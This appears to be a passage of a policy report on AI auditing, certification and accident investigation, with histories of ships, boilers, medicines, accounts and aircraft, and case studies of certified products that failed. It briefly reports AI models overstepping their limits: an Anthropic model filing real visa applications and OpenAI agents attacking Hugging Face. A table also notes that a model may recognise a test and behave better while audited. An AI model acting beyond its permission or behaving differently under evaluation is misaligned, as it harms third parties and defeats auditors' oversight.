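A finding can also lead to a product losing its certificate. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if a system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct it by a deadline. But the notified body first has to learn what went wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers must investigate their own incidents but have no specific duty to report the result. A provider could therefore discover a fault that undermines its certificate and repair one customer's system without the notified body learning the cause.

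Finally, a failure may show that the auditor was at fault. According to Sen. McNerney's office, an earlier version of SB 813 would have let certifiers revoke a certificate at any time, and let a state commission revoke a certifier's approval at any time. The enacted law has no certificates for AI systems, but it requires the state to write procedures for suspending or removing auditors for reasons including poor records and conduct that casts doubt on their competence.

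Harm caused by an audited system is no longer a separate reason to remove the auditor. This is sensible, because even a good auditor will have some clients whose systems fail. If each of an auditor's 200 clients has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident that year is 87 per cent. An investigator therefore needs to establish whether the auditor missed something that a competent auditor would have found.

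The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, would go further than California. It would make large frontier developers hire a licensed auditor twice a year. A federal centre would license the auditors, read their results, refer violations to the Attorney General and suspend auditors who broke the rules. The centre would also evaluate AI systems itself, so it would be a poor choice to investigate a failure that its own tests or licensees had missed.

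### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

The United States has no agency to investigate AI accidents in general. The NTSB can investigate when the AI is driving a vehicle, as it did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The nearest equivalent for computer security was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts that began reviewing major hacks in 2022. It could not issue subpoenas, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

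CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements, and the idea drew more support after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That month a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation with help from outside auditors, as MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported a call for a federal agency modelled on the NTSB. Outsiders had examined OpenAI's breach only because the company agreed to it.

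Mandatory reporting had not filled the gap. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

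The most detailed American proposal is a bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026. Johnson's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) describes the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that the bill would create. The president would appoint five members, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board would have its own engineers and forensic experts and could subpoena witnesses, but it would not assign legal fault or liability.

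Its scope would be fairly narrow, however. It would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain. It would not cover the nurse's refusal or a biased hiring tool.

Other proposals differ in who would investigate and what powers the investigators would have. A bipartisan bill from November would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of tech outages* (2026). StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* reports that the Aspen Policy Academy designed a process for a state to investigate AI incidents, with Utah as the model. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving one agency the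 power to obtain evidence and to order AI companies to fix what it finds.

An agency that could both investigate accidents and order repairs would get faults fixed sooner. But if a repair it had ordered caused the next accident, it would be investigating itself. The better argument for combining the powers is that AI has no equivalent of the FAA. The NTSB can do without the power to make rules because the FAA has it. An AI board that copied only the NTSB would send its recommendations mostly to companies that could ignore them. In a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Amodei proposed to fill that gap with regulation modelled on the FAA, including the power to block or reverse a release.

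Critics doubt that a new body is necessary. Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that House Republicans complained in December that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws. But enforcement, like the FTC's inquiry, might punish a company for misleading its customers without explaining why a model misbehaved.

Political control is a more serious worry. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls. An investigative board would have less power to abuse than a regulator, but a president could still try to influence it through its members. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended. Private auditors would avoid that problem, but they could not compel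 a company to hand over evidence, and the company would usually be paying them.

Speed is also a difficulty, because the NTSB took about a year to finish its report on the Washington collision, and a frontier developer may replace its main model several times in a year. The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary account of the facts within about 30 days, and an AI board could do the same. The board would also need the power to make a developer keep a copy of the old model.

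The federal government has so far concentrated on reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic reported the incident itself, and the department processed none of the applications. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for companies responding to incidents.

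## How certification began in older industries

Washington began designing a system for AI incident reports only after a series of incidents. Many people think safety certification also generally starts after a disaster. If it did in older industries, sceptics would have a good argument that AI auditors can do little until AI has failed badly.

The idea is easier to test with three separate dates for each industry: the first private scheme, the failure that prompted a legal mandate, and the start of compulsory checks before use. Private checks often began decades before the mandate.

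### Ships and electrical goods

In 1760, marine insurers who met at Lloyd's Coffee House in London formed a society, now called Lloyd's Register, to keep a register of ships. An insurer could rarely inspect a ship before agreeing to cover it, so the society sent surveyors, many of them retired sea captains, to examine ships in port. They graded each hull with one of the five vowels, from A for the best to U for the worst, and rated its masts, rigging and anchors as good, middling or bad. Subscribers paid for the register and used it to set premiums.

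Shipowners resented grades they had no part in setting, and started a rival register in 1799. The two registers merged in 1834 into one society, run by a committee of owners, merchants and insurers. The society published rules that a shipbuilder could read before starting work. This was fairer to owners, but they now paid the society that surveyed and graded their ships, much as companies pay the auditors of their AI systems today.

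Compulsory checks came later. Britain began requiring surveys of passenger steamships in 1846, seven years after an official inquiry into steamship accidents. In the 1870s Samuel Plimsoll, a member of Parliament, campaigned against owners who overloaded unsafe cargo ships, and a law of 1876 made owners paint a line on the hull to mark how deeply a loaded ship could sit in the water. But each owner chose where to put the line, and one ship from Cardiff reportedly had it on the funnel. A law of 1890 set the line's position. The Illinois audit law has a similar weakness to the 1876 law, because each AI developer sets its own danger thresholds.

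Electrical testing also began with insurers. Before the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, they worried that thousands of electric lights would set fire to the buildings, so they sent a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring. In 1894 Merrill used insurers' money to open a small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It tested whether wires, switches and other goods could start a fire or give someone a shock, and listed the products that passed. Insurers and city inspectors relied on the lists. Manufacturers later paid for the tests and for factory visits, during which UL checked that the goods on sale matched the sample it had tested. An AI auditor would likewise need to check that the model in use matches the one it tested, because the developer could replace it overnight.

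UL's tests became compulsory gradually, as cities wrote electrical codes, rather than because of a single disaster. Federal rules have required approved electrical equipment in most American workplaces since the 1970s. Brundage and colleagues report that the UL mark now appears on 22 billion products a year, but they conclude that product testing in general has often needed legal mandates to reach every manufacturer.

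### Steamboats

Steam boilers provide the best figures on what compulsory inspection can achieve. Accidents on American steamboats killed an estimated 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a draft paper by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994).

Congress reacted to particular disasters. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the causes of boiler explosions. Its researchers ran experiments from 1831 to 1836, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded.

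In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill, and the disaster persuaded the House to act. The new law required an inspection every six months but did not tell inspectors what to look for. Inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 that owners paid for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent as a result.

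A second law, passed in 1852, made the government pay the inspectors of passenger boats. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test instead of exploding. The law also required safety valves and an adequate water supply, and let inspectors license engineers.

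The yearly figures that Langlois and colleagues used average 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and 2.3 in 1853–60. Most of the fall came before the 1852 law. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law but a clear one from the 1852 law. Their model implies that about 131 explosions would have occurred between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, compared with the actual 47.

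The law probably does not account for all 84 of the missing explosions. Shortly before 1852, many boats had installed a pump that kept water flowing into the boilers while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. Glass water gauges became practical at about the same time, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers burst. Langlois and colleagues tested whether the drop might have begun in another year. They found no significant break in 1848 or 1850, and weaker breaks in 1854 and 1856 than in 1852. These results support the view that the law reduced explosions, but they do not show how much of the drop came from the pressure test and how much from the other requirements that began with it.

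### Factory boilers

Factories had no comparable federal law. In 1850 a boiler exploded at a hat factory in New York and killed more than 60 people, according to *George Herman Babcock*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* was still calling for compulsory inspection of boilers on land, which it said outnumbered those on water by hundreds to one.

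Private inspection had already begun. After a serious explosion in 1854, boiler users in Manchester, England, founded an association that inspected boilers but did not insure them. Another English company combined inspection with insurance in 1859, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written about 60 years later. The first American company to do so was the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), founded in Connecticut in 1866. According to the company's history, its founders thought insurance would encourage owners to accept inspections and would guarantee the quality of those inspections. If an inspector missed a fault, HSB could have to pay for the explosion.

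In HSB's early years, a factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. By about 1916, boiler insurers spent roughly half of their premiums on inspection, and Fitch warned that cutting this spending could lead to much larger losses. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, HSB also published standards for building boilers in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them a year later.

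Between 1906 and 1915, boiler inspectors recorded almost 1.7 million defects and judged 184,240 of them dangerous. In 1915 alone they found nearly 8,000 faulty pressure gauges and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge at all. These records show that inspectors could find common faults before anyone was hurt, but not how many explosions they prevented, since many of the dangerous boilers might have run for years without exploding.

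Explosions continued, partly because nobody had to buy insurance. HSB recorded 170 in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881). ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 for the same year and more than 2,000 for the decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year.

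### The Brockton explosion

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, less than three months after passing an inspection. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 117.

*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in HSB's magazine *The Locomotive*, describes the case in detail. Inspectors had first examined the boiler when it was new, in 1891, and it had been insured ever since. On 28 December 1904 an inspector examined the boiler internally and pronounced it perfectly safe. As far as the records showed, nobody used it again until the day before the explosion.

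The engineer does not seem to have let the boiler run dry. A metal plug that melts when the water falls too low was still intact. The likely cause was a crack in a lap seam, where the edge of one steel plate overlapped another. Such cracks start on the hidden surface between the plates, and an inspector could see one only after it had broken through. At the inquest, five boiler experts agreed that no known test could find one earlier.

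Three of those experts worked for boiler insurers, which had an interest in saying that no inspector could have found the crack, but the other two were state inspectors. After another lap-seam explosion in Massachusetts, Power Magazine also wrote that inspection could not have revealed the crack. It counted that explosion as the state's fourth very disastrous one of this kind within a few years.

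A different boiler design might have saved the Brockton workers, though more frequent inspections might not have. Engineers already knew how to join plates edge to edge and cover the joint with metal strips, which kept the boiler rounder and put less strain on the seam. The district attorney said the person morally responsible was whoever had devised the lap-seam boiler.

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after another explosion at a shoe factory, this time in Lynn. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, a five-man state board published the detailed rules in 1908. ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a code that other states could use, and published it in 1915 as the 1914 edition. The committee included boiler manufacturers, professors, a steel producer and an insurance engineer, so the companies that would have to follow the code helped write it. ASME reports that 49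 of the 50 states have since made parts of the code law.

Some manufacturers fought the boiler code written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, protested in 1914 against "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. But different rules in each state also cost manufacturers money. One campaigner for uniform laws reported seeing a boiler with 22 stamps to satisfy different authorities. AI developers that face separate rules in Illinois, California and the EU may come to want a common code for the same reason.

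Catastrophic boiler explosions are now rare, but it is hard to measure how much the code contributed to the decline. The National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, recorded 2,087 incidents in North America in 1996. This count cannot be compared with the 170 explosions of 1880, because it includes other pressure vessels and an "incident" can be a minor mechanical failure. Boilers and their use also changed. Manufacturers replaced wrought iron with steel and rivets with welds, and from the 1930s they could X-ray the welds. Many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors. Some of these improvements would have come without a code, although a code could spread them to manufacturers who would otherwise have kept using cheaper methods.

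### Medicines

From 1902, after contaminated vaccines and antitoxins had killed children, American makers of these products needed a federal licence. Companies could still sell most other new medicines without first showing they were safe. In 1905 the American Medical Association, a private body, set up a council to examine medicines, and its journal refused advertisements for those the council had not accepted.

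In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the product's taste, smell and appearance but not its safety, though even a very simple test on animals could have revealed the danger. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The council had not accepted the product, but Massengill did not need its approval to sell it.

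Congress had been arguing over a stronger drug law since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that manufacturers submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and the law passed in 1938. The company could then sell the drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend.

The FDA used this power against thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe injuries. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for better evidence, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. But the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors as part of a supposed trial, and the FDA later identified 17 affected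 American babies.

Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The law also normally required patients' consent for trials. The 1938 law had already largely prevented the thalidomide disaster in the United States, and Americans knew what Kelsey had prevented only because other countries had allowed the drug.

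### Company accounts

Modern auditing grew in the nineteenth century, as investors sent money abroad, especially to American railways, and wanted an independent accountant to check what the companies told them. By 1926, about four in five companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside audits.

The US stock market crashed in 1929, and by 1932 it had lost almost nine-tenths of its value. The Securities Act of 1933 generally required a company that wanted to sell new securities to the public to first publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. A second law, in 1934, created the Securities and Exchange Commission and led to yearly audits of listed companies. The crash gave legislators enough public support to require audits, although false accounts were only one of many problems behind it and audits might not have prevented it.

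The collapse of Enron, an energy trading company, exposed conflicts of interest in auditing. Enron used partnerships that it largely controlled to hide debts and inflate profits. In November 2001 it admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years, and it went bankrupt the next month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen therefore risked losing both contracts if its auditors challenged Enron's accounts, and it sometimes audited arrangements that it had helped to design.

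The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The United States had required audits for almost 70 years before it set up this board. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, although they note that the board's inspectors still find auditors who tick boxes and may miss larger problems. California, by contrast, plans to vet AI auditors before anyone has to hire one.

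### Aircraft

Early aircraft certification shows that governments can act before an industry has much of a record. Britain required airworthiness certificates for passenger aircraft in 1919, when it first allowed commercial flying after the First World War. In the United States, UL examined aircraft for insurers in the early 1920s. Congress passed a law in 1926 that let the government certify aircraft and license pilots, and officials approved the first aircraft design in 1927. Many small crashes had frightened the public, and aviation companies themselves asked for the law because they thought federal checks would attract passengers.

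### What the dates support

| Industry | First private scheme | Failure that prompted the mandate | Compulsory checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ships, Britain** | 1760, Lloyd's Register | Many steamship accidents, which led to an inquiry in 1839 | 1846, for passenger steamships |
| **Steamboat boilers, US** | None comparable to HSB | *Moselle*, 1838 | 1838, with a useful test from 1852 |
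| **Factory boilers, US** | 1866, HSB | Brockton, 1905 | 1907 in Massachusetts, though some cities acted earlier |
| **Electrical goods, US** | 1894, UL | No single disaster | City codes first, then most workplaces from the 1970s |
| **Medicines, US** | 1905, the doctors' council | Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 1938 for most new drugs |
| **Company accounts, US** | Nineteenth-century audits | Crash of 1929 | 1933, before public sales of new securities |
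| **Aircraft, US** | Early 1920s, UL | Many crashes, no single disaster | 1926–27 |

A famous disaster preceded the mandate in four of the seven cases, but private checks preceded it in six. In all seven, the mandate led to checks before use. The Brockton explosion is a reason to inspect the next boiler before someone lights it.

Disasters do not reliably produce mandates either. The steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865 and killed more than 1,500 people, but ASME says the country was busy rebuilding after the Civil War and had little interest in a full investigation. Mandates seem more likely to follow a disaster when someone has already done the preparatory work. The Senate had passed its steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded, HSB's boiler standards were 17 years old when the Brockton explosion happened, and Congress had been debating drug reform for four years before the sulfanilamide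 deaths.

The private schemes also learned from failures. The insurers who founded Lloyd's Register had paid for many lost ships, and the Manchester association was founded after an explosion. The sceptics are right that people need some experience of failure to know what to check, but that experience can come from small losses, tests or other countries. The Franklin Institute, for example, got some of it by bursting boilers in a quarry.

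The table is also a biased sample, because it includes only industries that ended up with certification. It would leave out an industry that became safe through better designs alone, or one that kept hurting people without provoking a law. Successful early checks are also easy to overlook. Suppose ten industries introduce checks early, and nine of them avoid a disaster. Ten others wait, and nine of them have a disaster followed by a law requiring checks. A historian who started from famous disasters would find ten, nine of them followed by new checks, and might conclude that checks come only after disasters, although half of the industries had introduced them beforehand.

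Prevented failures usually leave no record. The figure of 84 prevented steamboat explosions is an estimate from a model, and the thalidomide case is unusual because the experience of other countries showed what would have happened.

### How far AI resembles these industries

As of 2026, Illinois is set to require AI audits before anyone has agreed how to do them, much as Congress required steamboat inspections in 1838 without saying what inspectors should check. The 1838 law had no measurable effect, and Congress took 14 years to pass a better one. This history supports NetChoice's complaint about missing standards. But the remedy was a sound test and inspectors who did not depend on owners for their fees, and delaying regulation would not have provided either.

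Boilers changed slowly, which helped inspectors. The boiler at Brockton was more than 13 years old, and what an inspector learned about one boiler usually applied to others of the same type. Inspectors also knew the common causes of failure. HSB's list for 1915 has 22 named kinds of defect, such as corrosion and burned plates. A boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure will probably hold its working pressure, at least for a while, but software has no equivalent overload test.

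Medicines are a closer comparison, because every new drug may fail in a new way. Regulators therefore require tests of each drug for a particular use. An AI loan agent or hiring tool could go through a similar trial, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to test separately, and its developer may replace it before a long trial ends.

Insurers and governments could also count boiler explosions. Suppose 50,000 boilers each have a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in a year. If inspection halves that chance, explosions fall from about 100 a year to about 50, which is easy to see. The same method could work for wrong loan quotes, if someone records them. But suppose a catastrophic AI failure has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and audits halve it to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from 82 to 90 per cent, so a decade without one would be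 only weak evidence that the audits had worked.

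## Why certified products and companies have still failed

People can learn more about audits from the failure of a certified product than from ten years without a catastrophe, because after a failure investigators can compare what the certifier saw with what it could have seen. Courts, legislators and researchers have made that comparison for breast implants, an airliner, a garment factory and a dam.

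### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in many countries. European law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system, and the company chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. The dates and findings below come mainly from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, it also approved the design of PIP's silicone implants. The design file listed only a gel from the supplier Nusil as the filling, but PIP had been using a different, unapproved gel since October 2002.

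French health inspectors discovered the switch in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. A court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

Auditors from TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company checked PIP's purchasing department repeatedly between November 2004 and February 2009. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not alter its records of approved gel purchases from Nusil. Those records showed that it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of these implants, as many as in the previous three years combined.

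TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) sets out the company's defence that PIP had deceived it with false documents and that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. In court, the company added that an auditor could have found the gel shortage only by separating that gel from PIP's many other materials, calculating how much each implant needed and allowing for stocks. That would have been hard if purchases had only dipped, but in 2004 PIP bought none of the gel while production rose sharply. The French judges also noted that the auditors could simply have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

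The judges found that an unannounced visit would also have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard an audit was coming.

The certifier's legal duties were less clear. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the question of when a certifier must compensate patients to national law.

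This seems circular, since the evidence that would have obliged TÜV Rheinland to read the purchasing records was in those records. The French judges avoided this problem because the auditors admitted that they had checked the records. The auditors therefore had the evidence, whether or not they noticed it.

French courts took years to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this, and the highest court quashed the reversal in 2018. The Paris appeal court then found both TÜV companies liable for a limited period and awarded women provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In a parallel case, judges accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not prove that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements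 du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

In 2023 the highest court upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties but sent the question of compensation back to a lower court. The Aix judges had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began, even though they found that auditors should have spotted the problem in November 2004. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more rulings from 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

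TÜV Rheinland told the court that, according to French health officials, about 0.04 per cent of PIP's implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, which was normal for the industry, and that the rate rose only in late 2009. If so, an auditor with the purchasing records could have started investigating two years after the fraud began, while an investigator who waited for the rupture rate to rise would have started after seven.

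The European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies for medical devices make unannounced visits, and a later regulation requires at least one every five years. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to audit providers periodically but does not mention unannounced visits.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. The FAA allows a large manufacturer to appoint staff who decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a design meet FAA rules. The manufacturer still pays their salaries.

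The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of a design from 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

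Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a limited system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but key FAA engineers did not learn of these changes. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

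In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also found that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on the employees who did the FAA's work (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019).

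Some of those employees had recognized the danger. Business Jet Traveler reported a congressional finding that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them to the FAA. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to a sudden activation within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator years before the crashes.

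The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames both Boeing and the FAA. Each had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulations were defective. Only the Democratic staff wrote the report, but the inspector general and the international panel also found that the FAA had not understood MCAS.

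There are reasonable arguments for delegation. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA would need far more staff to do their work. American airlines also built an excellent safety record while the FAA was delegating. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but in December 2020 it passed a law that requires the FAA to approve every employee who acts on the agency's behalf and penalises manufacturers that interfere with those employees. When an EU vendor assesses its own hiring tool, its staff have more freedom than Boeing's engineers did, because they do not answer to any regulator while they work.

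The FAA had another chance to prevent harm after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, before any authority had grounded the aircraft.

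### The Ali Enterprises factory

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers fire safety as well as pay, hours and child labour.

The Italian certifier RINA issued the certificate, but a Pakistani subcontractor inspected the factory. A US accreditation body had approved RINA. Foreign clothing companies therefore relied on the accreditor's judgment of RINA, RINA's judgment of the subcontractor, and the subcontractor's judgment of the factory. Nobody further up the chain could correct the inspection without going to Karachi.

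The first official inquiries pointed to an electrical fault as the cause of the fire. Later investigators concluded that it was arson, and in 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of setting the fire after the owners refused an extortion demand. No inspector could have predicted that, but a factory needs usable exits however a fire starts. In 2018, Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, simulated the fire on a computer for lawyers supporting the victims' families. It concluded that ordinary safety measures could have saved many lives.

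RINA denied responsibility. KiK, the German retailer that bought most of the factory's clothes, agreed in 2016 to pay more than $5 million in compensation. Four survivors and relatives sued KiK in Germany, but the court dismissed the case in 2019 because they had filed it after the deadline under Pakistani law.

### The Brumadinho dam

In January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Brazilian rules required an outside firm to declare such dams stable, and TÜV SÜD, a German certifier unrelated to TÜV Rheinland, had declared this one stable in June and September 2018.

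Engineers judge a dam's stability by its **factor of safety**:

factor of safety = strength the dam has ÷ strength it needs to stay up

A dam with a factor of safety of 1.0 is about to fail. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for one especially dangerous possibility, in which wet mining waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. A dam with a factor of 1.09 fails if it is about 8 per cent weaker than the engineers think, compared with 23 per cent for a dam with a factor of 1.3.

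According to Brazilian prosecutors, another consulting firm required a safety factor of at least 1.3 and refused to declare the dam stable, so Vale gave the work to TÜV SÜD, which accepted 1.05. Brazilian standards set no minimum for this type of failure. In an email that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer had written that the dam would probably not pass and predicted that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD also had other contracts with Vale that it could lose.

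Vale's lawyers appointed four engineering experts to find the technical cause but not to assign blame. In December 2019 the experts reported that the waste had liquefied within seconds. The dam was steep and poorly drained, the waste inside was loose and brittle, and heavy rain had weakened it further. The instruments had detected no clear warning signs. A month later, prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility.

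The case partly supports the view that certification is premature without settled standards, since the lack of an agreed minimum let the certifier choose one that its client's dam could meet. But the certifier knew the margin was narrow, because it had calculated it seven months before the collapse.

### Five causes of failure

| Cause | Example | How it could happen with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow scope** | TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's procedures but did not test the gel in its implants. | An auditor confirms that a developer has a testing policy but runs no tests. |
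| **Announced visits** | PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel before each audit. | A developer assigns extra staff to review alerts during the audit, or a model recognises the test and behaves better. |
| **Dependence on the client** | Vale replaced a consultant that wanted a wider safety margin. | A developer drops an evaluator after a critical report. |
| **Delegation to the maker** | Boeing's employees did the FAA's checking. | The vendor of a hiring tool assesses the tool and signs its own declaration. |
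| **Changes after approval** | PIP switched gels five years after the first approval of its quality system. | A vendor replaces the model behind a certified loan agent. |

Most of the failures had more than one cause. PIP's fraud depended on the audit's narrow scope and announced visits as well as the change of gel, so a certifier that fixed only one weakness might still have missed the fraud. Boeing also changed MCAS, but during certification, after it had given the FAA an early description of the system.

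In all four cases, somebody could see the danger before anyone died or fell ill, in a purchasing record, a simulator, a barred window or a calculation. The cases are therefore poor evidence that a check can work only after a failure. They show more clearly that a certificate can create false confidence, because airlines, patients and clothing companies relied on approvals that did not deserve their trust.

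These cases also cannot show how often certificates fail, because people remember them for the failures. If four of a million certified products cause disasters, the certifiers may be doing well. To find out whether changing the rules would make auditors more reliable, researchers need to compare auditors who work under different rules.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, made this comparison in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and waste water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

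The system had many formal safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An honest audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, but factories paid about 24,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

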